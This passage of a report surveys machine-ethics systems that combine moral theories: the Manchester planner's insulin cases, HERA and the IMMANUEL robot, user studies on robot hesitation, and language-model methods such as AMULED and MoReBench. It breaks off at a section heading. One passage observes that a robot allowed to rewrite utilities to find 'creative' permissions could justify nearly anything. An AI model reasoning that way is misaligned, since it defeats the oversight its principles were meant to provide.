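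For the main experiment, Kolker and colleagues use a larger model with 286 combinations of state and time. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and each step lasts ten minutes. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at every step without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being arrested and having to wait. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without her insulin. Hal can also leave her money. A large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin, and a small sum has a 0.1 chance.

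The tests use two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's. Some tests also include a ban on stealing, or a milder rule that allows stealing with compensation.

| Theories and ranking | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 | 44.5 ms |
| Hal above Carla | steal | 0 | 44.0 ms |
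| Carla above Hal | wait | 0 | 44.7 ms |
| Hal, Carla and the ban equal | steal | 0.237 | 59.2 ms |
| Hal and the compensation rule equal, both above Carla | steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 | 57.7 ms |

The 0.109 in the first row must come from attacks supported by Carla's theory, in the cases where she dies. The second row fits this explanation, because ranking Hal's theory higher blocks those attacks and brings the figure down to 0, although Hal is no safer. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 comes from cases in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their own second question rules this out. Stealing gives Hal his best chance, so his theory can't support an attack on it, however things turn out.

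The other figures depend on how often the theft takes place. For it to happen, Hal has to survive one step, avoid arrest and survive another step, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. The ban adds an attack in exactly those cases, so the total is 0.109 + 0.128 = 0.237. With the compensation rule, only the 30% of thefts that the money fails to cover are attacked, which adds 0.038 to the original 0.109 and gives 0.147. If Carla's theory ranked below Hal's, the 0.109 would disappear, so it is likely that the ranking in the last row is a misprint and that all three theories had equal rank.

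This breakdown also shows why stealing wins here but loses in the small version. In the larger model, Hal usually dies or is arrested before he can steal anything, so the ban on stealing usually doesn't apply. If he were certain to get the insulin, the ban would add 1.0 to the score for stealing, and Carla's likely death would add about 0.85. Waiting would score only about 1.0, so the planner would choose it, even though stealing would be more likely to save Hal's life than before.

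### Goals, budgets and running time

A robot also has ordinary goals, and some moral behaviour could prevent it from reaching them. For example, an automated investment manager might donate to charity until the company is bankrupt. Kolker and colleagues therefore let the designer set a budget. The planner removes every policy whose expected cost exceeds this budget, then compares the remaining policies morally.

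They tested this on the insulin case. The goal was for Hal to get insulin, each step had a cost of 1, and the budget was 18.5. The only moral theories were concern for Carla and the absolute ban on stealing. The planner chose a policy that could involve theft, yet its non-acceptability was 0. Policies that never reach the insulin exceed the budget, so they were excluded before they could support an attack on the chosen policy. The budget in effect ranks above every moral theory, and a score of 0 means only that no remaining policy provides grounds for an objection.

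Each test took between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds on a laptop. Larger problems will be much harder, because the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and the program compares each policy's histories with those of the others. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory use to grow exponentially. They recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and suggest sampling histories instead of listing them all.

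### Entering the same theory twice

The 2025 formula adds up attacks from different theories, so the result may depend on how many theories the designer lists. One way to test this is to enter a theory a second time, with equal rank. The test is original to this report, but it uses the small insulin model and counts attacks as Kolker and colleagues do.

| Theories | Waiting | Stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
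| Utilitarianism and the ban | 0.84 | 1.00 | wait |
| Utilitarianism twice and the ban | 1.68 | 1.00 | steal |
| Both theories twice | 1.68 | 2.00 | wait |

The second copy of utilitarianism reverses the choice even though it adds no moral information. A designer is unlikely to enter an identical theory twice, but near-copies are a more realistic problem because the theories are supposed to come from owners, regulators and the people affected. One group might propose utilitarianism and another a rule to minimise deaths, and in this case the two would support the same attacks.

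Unlike credences, a ranking can't divide a theory's influence between its versions. Ranking the copy below the ban would block the copy's attacks on waiting, but the designer would first have to notice that it is a copy.

The 2023 version doesn't have this problem. It records only whether an argument has been attacked, so a second attack on the same argument changes nothing.

Other argument-based systems also ignore the number of arguments on each side. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) proposes a system based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which permits an action only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each argument gives one person's reason for or against the action. The system compares the strength of individual reasons, so repeating a reason would make no difference.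 This rule comes from contractualism, and a utilitarian would reject it because many small harms can add up to a large one, so a planner meant to be neutral between theories can't simply adopt it.

### "Worst of both worlds" results

Kolker and colleagues warn that their way of combining theories is fairly simple and could lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions when theories are directly incompatible. They don't give an example, but a small change to the library case produces one.

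Suppose the student is certain to pass with the book and certain to fail without it. The library also has an experimental search tool with a 10% chance of finding the book without using anyone's data, and a 90% chance of leaking the data and finding nothing.

| Action | Result | Acceptability (2023) | Non-acceptability (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | breach, pass | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ignore | no breach, fail | 0 | 1.0 |
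| Use the tool | 10%: no breach, pass; 90%: breach, fail | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The 2023 program would use the tool, which will probably both violate the students' privacy and let the student fail. Utilitarianism favors recommending the book, and the data rule favors ignoring it. The program chooses the tool because it gives an outcome that both theories condemn no more weight than an outcome that only one condemns. The 2025 formula counts both objections and rejects the tool, but leaves the other two actions tied. It can reject the tool only because it adds up attacks from different theories, which is also why a duplicate theory can change its choice.

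## Explaining the verdicts to people

People who have to act on a verdict, or who disagree with it, usually want to know how the program reached it. The Manchester planner can show them its list of arguments and attacks. HERA explains a verdict by finding the part of the ethical principle that decided the case and turning it into a sentence.

### The robot IMMANUEL

IMMANUEL (Interactive Moral Machine based on Multiple Ethical Principles) is a 3D-printed robot head that can speak and move its eyes, head and jaw. Lindner and colleagues give it a causal agency model and a principle, and HERA returns a verdict and a list of the conditions that the action met or violated. The robot then picks a matching sentence pattern and a sequence of movements from a database. The movements are meant to make it look as if it is thinking.

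In the case of Mr Smith, the lie violates the fourth condition of double effect, so IMMANUEL outputs the explanation that the principle doesn't allow lying because lying would use a bad means. This explains the verdict, but a nurse who heard it would not learn that the bad means is Mr Smith's false belief.

### Extracting reasons from a principle

Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, describe a way to find the particular facts behind a verdict. They write out the principle as a logical formula about the case and search the formula for three kinds of reason:

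- **Sufficient reason:** a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, whatever else is true.
- **Necessary reason:** a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been the opposite.
- **Necessary part of a sufficient reason:** a necessary reason that is contained in a sufficient one. This adapts an idea about causes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

Their example is a trolley case with one person on each track. Person 1 dies if the bystander refrains, and person 2 dies if the bystander pulls the lever. Each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1, and both actions are neutral.

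If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives. The do-no-harm principle permits refraining if both of these conditions hold:

- Person 1's death is not bad, or refraining does not cause it.
- Person 2's survival is not bad, or refraining does not cause it.

There are four minimal ways to satisfy both conditions, each combining one half of the first line with one half of the second. HERA discards the two that require person 1's death not to be bad, because the model lists it as bad. The other two are sufficient reasons. In one, refraining causes neither the death nor the survival. In the other, refraining doesn't cause the death and the survival isn't bad.

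The two conditions are the necessary reasons. Since the death is bad, the first condition can hold only if refraining doesn't cause the death, so HERA shortens this condition to "refraining does not cause the death of person 1". Both sufficient reasons contain this fact, but neither contains the whole second condition, so HERA is left with a single short explanation.

To explain a prohibition, the program negates the formula and runs the same search. The table shows the resulting explanations under do-no-harm and under the deontological principle, which permits any action that isn't bad in itself.

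| Principle | Pull the lever | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | forbidden, because pulling causes the death of person 2 | permissible, because refraining does not cause the death of person 1 |
| Deontological | permissible, because pulling is not bad | permissible, because refraining is not bad |

HERA works out the content of its do-no-harm explanations from the equations, whereas its deontological explanations only repeat a number that the modeller typed in. Lindner and Möllney point out that, according to many textbooks, deontology forbids pulling the lever, and that a modeller can get this verdict by giving the pull a negative utility. The explanation would then be that pulling the lever is bad, which won't persuade anyone who doubted it.

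The method's great advantage is that it derives the explanation and the verdict from the same formula. Nobody has to write extra material, and HERA can't cite a consideration that the principle didn't use. This also makes odd assumptions easier to notice. For the original model of the overloaded boat, the explanation would be that the crew may throw the biggest person overboard because doing so does not cause that person's death. Most listeners would immediately object to this reasoning, which exposes the problem with the but-for test. An explanation of why the smart home refused to evacuate during a fire would have exposed its odd assumption too, by citing the lights as a bad means.

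### When there is no short explanation

Suppose that pulling the lever kills two people, and that the model lists their deaths separately. Either death is enough for the do-no-harm principle to forbid pulling, so there are two sufficient reasons. Neither death is necessary, because the principle would still forbid pulling if only one person died. The necessary reasons all contain an "or", for example "pulling causes the death of the first person or of the second". No sufficient reason contains one of these, so the third kind of reason doesn't exist here, and HERA can use only the other two.

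Philosophers call this overdetermination. The two polluting factories posed the same problem for but-for causes, but here the effect is the verdict. Whether the problem arises depends on how the modeller records the consequences. If the model recorded "the two people die" as one consequence, as HERA's usual trolley model does with the five, there would be one sufficient reason and the explanation would be short again.

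Lindner and Möllney report that explaining why refraining is permissible takes very little time under do-no-harm but several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under double effect, even for this tiny case. The program lists every minimal reason, and the number of reasons can grow exponentially. They also note that their logical language can label things good, bad or neutral but can't compare arbitrary utilities, so it would need an extension to explain why a total of 4 beats a total of −4.

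HERA's explanations also don't adjust to what the listener already knows. Someone who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death counts against an action, and HERA can't explain further. In some situations, a principle is the wrong kind of reason to give. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. It would be terrible to tell the friend "I came because visiting you causes no harm", even if it is true.

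### Can people recognise the principle?

One test of an explanation is whether people can tell from it which principle the robot follows. Krarup and colleagues tested this with contrastive explanations, which answer "why this plan and not that one?" A user suggests a change to the robot's plan, and the system contrasts the two versions. For example, if a user suggests leaving the lever alone, a utilitarian robot could reply that four more people would die.

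They also examined explanations without such a contrast. In their user study, the generated explanations helped people understand the ethical principles behind the robot's plans. This is the most relevant kind of evidence for HERA's explanations because the researchers know which principle the robot used, so a participant can identify it correctly even while thinking it is awful.

### Arguing with a robot about lying

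Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017), in *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, had people talk to IMMANUEL about whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot first signalled that it was unsure, then disagreed with whatever view the participant took and asked for a justification.

At the start of the conversation, participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgements were more certain of their view than those who leaned towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Both groups included people who argued for lying and people who argued against it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that social robots need more fine-grained representations of moral reasons, which seems right, since a module that returns "forbidden: bad means" covers only a small part of what people brought up.

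The 2017 HERA paper also reports that talking to the robot, IMMANUEL, seemed to help some people become aware of their own moral views. That is plausible, but it may have little to do with the robot having several theories. IMMANUEL contradicted people and made them give reasons, which a person with no ethical theory could also do.

### Do the principles disagree in the hard cases?

HERA's builders want a robot to hesitate when its principles conflict. This would be more useful if the principles conflicted in the cases that people find hard. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence on whether they do.

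Kuhnert and colleagues compared the trolley and boat dilemmas with a third, in which doctors can save a pregnant woman's triplets only with a treatment that kills her. The utilitarian and Pareto principles give different verdicts on refraining from action in the trolley and pregnancy cases, but the same verdict in the boat case. The researchers therefore predicted that people would find the boat case easier.

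Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder decision in each pair.

| Pair | Choices for the harder dilemma |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 to 30 |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 to 22 |
| Trolley and boat | 44 to 16 |

The choices fit the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than the HERA paper suggests when it refers to "exactly those cases" that people rate as difficult. The 38 to 22 result is borderline, since the paper reports it as significant at the 0.05 level but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. Participants also rated the difficulty of their chosen dilemma from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not differ significantly. They were told to aim at saving lives, which may have made the boat case look easier. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert,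 Lindner and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern from 60 participants, apparently the same ones, so it isn't a replication.

The larger problem is that only one of the three dilemmas, the boat story, was supposed to be easy, so some other feature of that story could explain the result. Kuhnert and colleagues modelled a second dilemma of this type, about shooting down a hijacked plane, but didn't include it in the experiment. The prediction also depends on how the modeller describes the boat case. If the modeller distinguishes dying by being thrown overboard from dying when the boat sinks, the Pareto principle permits refraining, and the theory would predict that the boat case is as hard as the trolley case.

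### How people react to a hesitant robot

A robot that admits its uncertainty might seem more trustworthy or worse at its job. Stellmach and Lindner first examined this in a pilot study with 80 German-speaking participants, reported in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*. Everyone watched a video in which the robot IMMANUEL described the footbridge dilemma and said it would push the man. It said so plainly in the version shown to 45 participants, while in the version shown to the other 35 it spoke slowly, looked around, and added "hm", "I think" and "probably".

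The researchers expected people to blame the hesitant robot more, because hesitation seems human and earlier research had found that people blame a humanlike robot more than a mechanical-looking one for sacrificing one person to save five.

Across all participants, the median blame was 4 out of 5 for both robots, and the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.052). Stellmach and Lindner then excluded the 27 people who already knew the trolley problem. Among the remaining 53, median blame was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one (p = 0.029). Hesitation had little effect on whether people thought the push was wrong (77% with the hesitant robot and 73% with the confident one). It also made no significant difference to how warm, competent, moral or unsettling the robot seemed.

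A result that appears only after the researchers drop a third of the sample deserves some suspicion, but Stellmach and Lindner (2019) later reported two experiments in which people new to the dilemma again blamed the uncertain robot more. The second experiment suggested that they did so because the uncertain robot seemed more humanlike.

These findings don't refute HERA's proposal, because the robot in the video never explained its doubt. It didn't mention that one principle permits the push and another forbids it, or ask anyone for advice. It hesitated and then recommended the push, which 66 of the 80 participants said they wouldn't do. Stellmach and Lindner suggest testing whether people would react differently to a robot that hesitated and then left the man alone.

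### Four answers to the same dilemma

In one experiment, people did see answers from different theories together. Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, recruited 200 people on the research platform Prolific and gave each one of three dilemmas. The first was the lie to Mr Smith. In the second, a robot in a coal mine can divert a runaway train so that it kills one miner instead of four. In the third, a robot looks after a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film the parent has forbidden.

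Each participant watched four videos of IMMANUEL, one for each answer: utilitarian, deontological, fatalistic and creative. The fatalistic answer was that it doesn't matter what the robot does because every option is wrong, and the creative answer was an attempt to find a way out of the dilemma. The table shows which answer people preferred.

| Dilemma | Fatalistic | Utilitarian | Deontological | Creative |
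|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine (64 people) | 9 | 12 | 4 | 39 |
| Lying (73 people) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| Child (63 people) | 2 | 11 | 31 | 19 |

The creative answer won in the two dilemmas where earlier participants had been unsure what was right. The deontological answer won in the child dilemma, where most people had thought the robot should obey the parent.

Unsurprisingly, people like an answer that avoids the harm. To produce one, the program changes the model until the principle permits an action. For Mr Smith, it adds the action of reminding him how good life with his grandchildren is, which motivates him without a lie. At present, a person has to write the new version of the model by hand. The permitted changes also include raising the utility of a bad consequence on the grounds that it isn't so bad, and a robot that made enough of these changes could justify nearly anything.

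Of the 200 participants, 175 thought the four versions of the robot had different personalities. This supports one of the original reasons for building HERA, that different moral views could give robots different characters. But people may not connect those characters with the theories as philosophers would. In the child dilemma, 48 of 63 people reportedly picked the utilitarian robot as the "principled" one, although its theory favours showing the forbidden film. Either participants use the word very differently from philosophers, or two labels in the paper are swapped.

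### Advice, trust and better decisions

More recent studies suggest caution about what explanations achieve. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, published in 2025, reports an experiment in which participants received advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Only some of them were also given an argument for the advice, but it influenced judgements in both groups. If advice alone can change people's judgements, then people who change their minds after hearing HERA's reasons may not have understood or weighed them.

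*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how agreeing with an AI adviser's decision and agreeing with its reasoning each affect people's reliance on it in moral dilemmas. The distinction matters for a multi-theory reasoner such as HERA, whose three original modules all permit throwing the switch but for different reasons. A user who accepts the verdict may accept only one of those reasons.

People may also trust such systems more with moral compliance than with moral decision-making. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 participants in which the average preference for an AI was 46.9 when its role was compliance and 34.5 when it was decision-making. In the decision-making group, 52% mentioned that moral situations are unique, compared with 33% in the compliance group. Checking an action against one stated principle resembles compliance,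 while settling a conflict between principles is closer to decision-making. If the result applies to HERA, people would accept its individual verdicts more readily than any rule for combining them.

Some evidence suggests that hearing several viewpoints helps people notice ethical issues. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants discussed the ethics of technology designs in groups that included AI agents. Their awareness of ethical issues improved more than their reasoning about the consequences of a design. Participants gave much of the credit to the stages in which they identified the people affected and wrote reviews from those people's perspectives. However, these viewpoints belonged to different stakeholders, who can disagree even when they apply the same ethical theory.

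None of these experiments compares people who see several theories' verdicts with people who see only one, so they can't show that seeing several improves anyone's decisions. They also can't show that a verdict is right. Most participants in the footbridge study would have refused to push the man, but a committed utilitarian would conclude that they were wrong.

This makes improvement hard to measure, but people can agree more easily on errors in a model than on answers to a dilemma. Researchers could plant an error, such as the −1 for having the lights on in the burning smart home. They could then show some people a single verdict with its reason and others the verdicts and reasons of several modules. The utilitarian module would recommend evacuating, and the double-effect module would forbid it because of the lights. If more people in the second group found the error, utilitarians and their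 critics could agree that the comparison had helped.

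## Using language models to apply the theories

HERA cannot judge a case until someone has written equations for it. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can read the case in ordinary English and judge it by whichever theory the prompt names. A designer could use one to write the formal description, to replace the modules, or to combine their verdicts. The first use is the easiest to check, because a person can read and correct the description before any module runs.

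### Writing the description

In most programs of this kind, the language model translates a text into a logic program, which a conventional solver then runs. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, cites evidence that this method improves reasoning about statutes. It also supplies a reference program for every case.

The program closest to the Paris framework is LLM2LAS, from *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025). Its language model turns the sentences of a story into facts, so "Sam moved to the bathroom" becomes go_to(sam, bathroom). LLM2LAS then answers questions about the story using the event calculus, the logic that Berreby and colleagues use to track events. If an answer is wrong, a learning module looks for the missing commonsense knowledge. LLM2LAS isn't an ethics program, but the first layer of the Paris framework needs facts of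 this kind as input.

For a moral description of the trolley case, the language model would have to supply utilities and intentions as well as events. The equation it writes for the five deaths would also determine whether refraining causes them. The model might make that choice without pointing it out, but the description is a short text file, so a reader can find the line and change it.

Language models may also give different answers to the same factual question. This is a problem for logical proofs, in which a fact can't be true at one step and false at the next. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) handles this by sampling several answers about a fact, taking the majority, and storing the result for the rest of the reasoning. In a multi-theory reasoner, this would give every module the same answers, including any wrong ones.

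### Three models trained on three theories

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) was an early attempt to replace the modules with trained models. It used copies of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model from 2021, trained on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue parts of a dataset called ETHICS. The utilitarian model scores an action directly. The deontological model estimates the probability that a human being is permitted to do it. The virtue model picks whichever of 695 character traits best fits the action, and the score is how positive the word for that trait is.

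Takeshita and colleagues combined the scores by maximising expected choiceworthiness. They gave each theory equal credence because surveyed philosophers split almost evenly between them. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column covers a part of ETHICS about everyday morality that none of the models had trained on.

| Model | Own theory | Own theory, harder cases | Everyday morality |
|---|---|---|---|
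| Utilitarian | 81.6 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| Deontological | 78.0 | 59.4 | 71.5 |
| Virtue | 76.3 | 50.9 | 77.1 |
| Combined | – | – | 82.3 |

The combination agrees with everyday morality more often than any single model. Such agreement is a strange measure of success, since one reason for using theories was that everyday morality may be wrong. Takeshita and colleagues accept that perfect agreement would be undesirable.

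Their method normalises each model's scores over only the actions under consideration, so a choice between two actions reduces to a majority vote among the three models, unless a model scores both actions equally.

The larger problem is the training data. The crowdworkers who made the utilitarian part of the ETHICS dataset rated only the well-being of the person in the sentence, not that of everyone affected. A model that learned these ratings perfectly could approve of a theft because the thief ends up richer. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they used ETHICS because no other dataset was based on ethical theories.

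Takeshita and colleagues also asked three philosophy PhD students to compare the combined model with Delphi, a model trained on everyday moral judgements. On 16 pairs of actions, the combined model matched the students' judgement 14 times and Delphi matched it 13 times. All three students thought neither model would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. Showing the three theories' separate scores didn't count as an explanation, though the researchers had hoped it would.

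### Five theories training one agent

Newer models can write out their reasoning, and a designer can change which theory they apply by changing the prompt. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used such a model to train software agents. Their system, AMULED, prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to judge by one of five "moral clusters": consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. Care ethics emphasises relationships and the needs of particular people.

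Each cluster is a list of theories with a few key concepts. The consequentialist cluster includes utilitarianism but also ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interest. The deontological cluster includes both Kantian ethics and divine command theory. Theories in the same cluster often conflict, so it is hard to say what a correct "consequentialist" answer would be.

For every situation, the program describes the agent's surroundings in words and asks for a probability for each available action, once per cluster. It then merges the five answers with a method from engineering for combining sensor readings:

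1. It measures how far each cluster's probabilities are from those of the others, and gives distant ones less weight.
2. It raises the weight of clusters whose probabilities are more evenly spread, and so less confident.
3. It takes the weighted average.
4. It combines this average with itself four times using Dempster's rule, a formula for pooling evidence. Here that means raising each probability to the fifth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

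Suppose four clusters give one action 0.6 and another 0.4, while the fifth gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.5 for each action. This method cuts the fifth cluster's weight from 20% to about 4%, which raises the first action's average to 0.58. The last step then raises it to about 0.83.

Treating agreement as a sign of reliability makes sense for sensors, because a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. But a moral theory in that position may be the only one that accounts for what is wrong with an action. Near-copies of a theory are also a problem, because they agree with one another and so look reliable.

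The merged probability serves as a reward. The agent first learns its ordinary task by trial and error. In further training, it is rewarded more for actions the clusters favour and penalised for departing too far from what it had learned.

Dubey and colleagues tested this in two simple simulations. In one, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk in a room with five crying babies and six sleeping ones. Entering a baby's square soothes it if it is crying and wakes it if it is asleep. In the other, a car drives along a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely, and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic by driving close to them.

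| Training | Milk task | Driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task only | Fast, but ignores the babies | Avoids collisions well, but ignores the grandmothers |
| Hand-written moral reward | Best overall | Most rescues, but many collisions and lane changes |
| Simulated human feedback | Worse than AMULED | About 10 rescues and 4 collisions |
| AMULED | Nearly perfect with the babies, but doesn't always find an ideal route | More rescues than with simulated human feedback, but more collisions than with ordinary training |

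The "human" feedback came from programs that followed ethical rules, and no people rated the agents' behaviour. AMULED's merging method beat a majority vote, a plain average and taking the single highest belief on most of the moral goals, though not on lane changes.

These results show that feedback from a language model can replace some hand-written rewards. They provide much less evidence about moral uncertainty, because hardly any theory recommends waking babies and the prompt itself includes an instruction to consider whether a move disturbs sleeping babies or soothes crying ones.

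The driving task does contain a conflict, and there the consequentialist cluster mostly stayed in its lane and rescued fewer people than the other clusters. This could be a reasonable judgement about the risk of a crash or a failure to apply the theory. In HERA, a user could find out which by looking up the utilities. GPT-4o-mini itself certainly made some mistakes in the milk task. It sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking the baby would be wrong, then went right anyway, although going up would also have brought it closer to the milk.

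### Letting a language model do the combining

AMULED combines the theories with a formula, but its prompt could also have the language model combine them. The prompt lists a credence for each cluster, and Dubey and colleagues always set one credence to 1 and the rest to 0. If a designer set two credences to 0.5, the model would have to balance those two clusters itself. It might do so sensibly, but nobody could tell whether it had used a voting rule, weighed the stakes or only written something that sounded balanced.

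*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines moral scores from several language models outside the models themselves, according to each model's estimated reliability. It then adjusts how the outlying models represent moral theories to bring them closer to the consensus. Like AMULED, it treats disagreement partly as error. This is reasonable if the models are all estimating the same thing, but a utilitarian and a Kantian module are supposed to give different answers.

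Any method that merges stated probabilities also depends on those probabilities reflecting how strongly each theory favours an action. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, in *Dropouts in Confidence*, note that language models tend to be overconfident, whereas people show considerable uncertainty about moral dilemmas. When a model prompted to apply a theory gives an action a probability of 0.9, the number may therefore reflect the model's overconfidence more than the theory's support for the action.

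### How well models reason within a named theory

The most detailed test of language models' ability to apply ethical theories is part of *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. That part has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy listed the points that good reasoning within the assigned theory should include or avoid, and weighted each one. Another language model checks which points a response contains.

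| Theory | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | – |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | – |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9 to 74.7 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3 to 72.2 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | – | 41.3 to 72.0 |

Contractarianism bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept. The models tested date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's models are stronger in general but won't necessarily score better, because Chiu and colleagues found that scores on the main benchmark of 1,000 scenarios had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

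High-quality reasoning that experts wrote for 30 cases from the main benchmark averaged only 0.53 out of 1, so a score of 65 for Kantian ethics doesn't necessarily mean that a model gets a third of the theory wrong. The scores also come mainly from the models' intermediate "thinking", which for closed models is often just a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 27.9 for virtue ethics may be low partly because its summary was short.

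Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, show that the wording of the points greatly affects models' scores. They found that 44% of the points in 500 of the main scenarios broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After two language models rewrote those points, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 rose from 70.2 to 89.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 73.0 to 90.2.

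This is good evidence that the original scores were too low. But Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, also reached 89.0, so the rewritten points hardly separate strong models from weak ones. The rewriting didn't cover the 150 theory scenarios, so nobody knows how much scores on them would rise.

Another test, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), scores answers by the standards of three theories. GPT-5 averaged 92.6 for deontology, 85.0 for utilitarianism and 89.1 for virtue, while people averaged 76.9, 73.8 and 72.7. High scores on all three are welcome in an adviser but would be a warning sign in a module meant to apply one theory, because a utilitarian module that always meets Kantian standards probably isn't applying utilitarianism.

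These benchmarks are hard to compare. As *Position* (2026) points out, researchers have no shared dataset that maps theories to rules, so each benchmark has its own version of what a theory requires. Hand-written modules also differ in how they define a theory, but their definitions are only a few lines long and so are easy to compare.

### What the designer gains and gives up

Language models can apply the theories to many more situations than systems such as HERA, because they can start from a written story. In one *MoReBench* scenario, a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness near an unexplored summit. Turning back would protect the climber, but the team would lose its only chance this season to collect medical data. To use HERA here, someone would first have to choose variables for the illness, the research and the team's reputation, and assign a number to each.

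In exchange, the designer loses the shared causal model. The language model interprets the story separately for each theory, so the utilitarian answer might be based on the climber recovering and the Kantian answer on the climber dying, in which case they would disagree about the medical facts. A designer could reduce this risk by first having the model list the consequences, then including that list in the prompt for every theory. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) contains a prompt that would suit the first step, asking for the consequences of each action in at most two sentences.

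The verdicts are also harder to repeat. Dubey and colleagues used the setting that makes a model's answers vary least, but the answers can still change when the text does. Zhu and Lazar review work which found that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Such details wouldn't affect HERA's verdicts unless someone added them to its model of the situation.

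### Telling the theory from the prompt

A "Kantian" prompt and a "utilitarian" prompt may give different verdicts because one is longer or mentions harm more often, rather than because the theories differ. The format of a prompt can also push a model towards a theory. For example, the template in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the model a sample answer in which one step is to evaluate consequences and harms.

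Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, provide some of the controls such a test needs. They gave three small open models the same dilemmas with a neutral instruction, an instruction naming Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, or one that also defined the theory. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each theory. Naming or defining a theory changed which theory's reasons the models gave. It raised that theory's score and lowered its rival's, and the two changes differed by about 0.75 to 1 point.

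Editing the models' internal states worked much less well. Xu and Sun calculated how a theory's instruction changed these states, then added that change directly, without the instruction. The "Kantian" and "utilitarian" edits had nearly the same effect and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Both edits mostly encoded a general request to apply some ethical framework. A control edit made from a non-moral paragraph of the same length had no effect, so the effect of the other edits didn't come from extra text alone.

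In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found partly distinct internal patterns for five ethical frameworks in language models, but their detectors also relied on the standard phrases in each framework's test questions.

Xu and Sun scored the reasons in an answer but not its verdict, so a model could still give Kantian reasons for a verdict it would have reached without the Kantian prompt. Testing the verdicts takes two further steps. The first is to write several prompts for each theory and compare the verdicts they produce. If two utilitarian prompts lead to different verdicts in 25% of cases, and a utilitarian and a Kantian prompt do so in 30%, most of the apparent disagreement between the theories could come from wording.

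The second step is to change one fact at a time and see whether the right verdicts change. The table shows how each change should affect the verdict on throwing the switch in the trolley case.

| Change to the case | Utilitarianism | Ban on killing | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | permissible | forbidden | permissible |
| Five people are on the sidetrack and one on the main track | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
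| The five survive only because the one dies | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| The trolley would only injure the person on the sidetrack | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| The bystander has had a miserable morning | permissible | forbidden | permissible |

If a model's verdicts when prompted with a theory match that theory's column, the model is responding to the facts that matter under that theory. The trolley problem is so famous that a model may have memorized the answers, so the test should use new stories with the same structure. HERA's modules could supply the expected verdicts for these stories if someone first checks the modules for encoding mistakes.

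## Whether using several theories avoids choosing one

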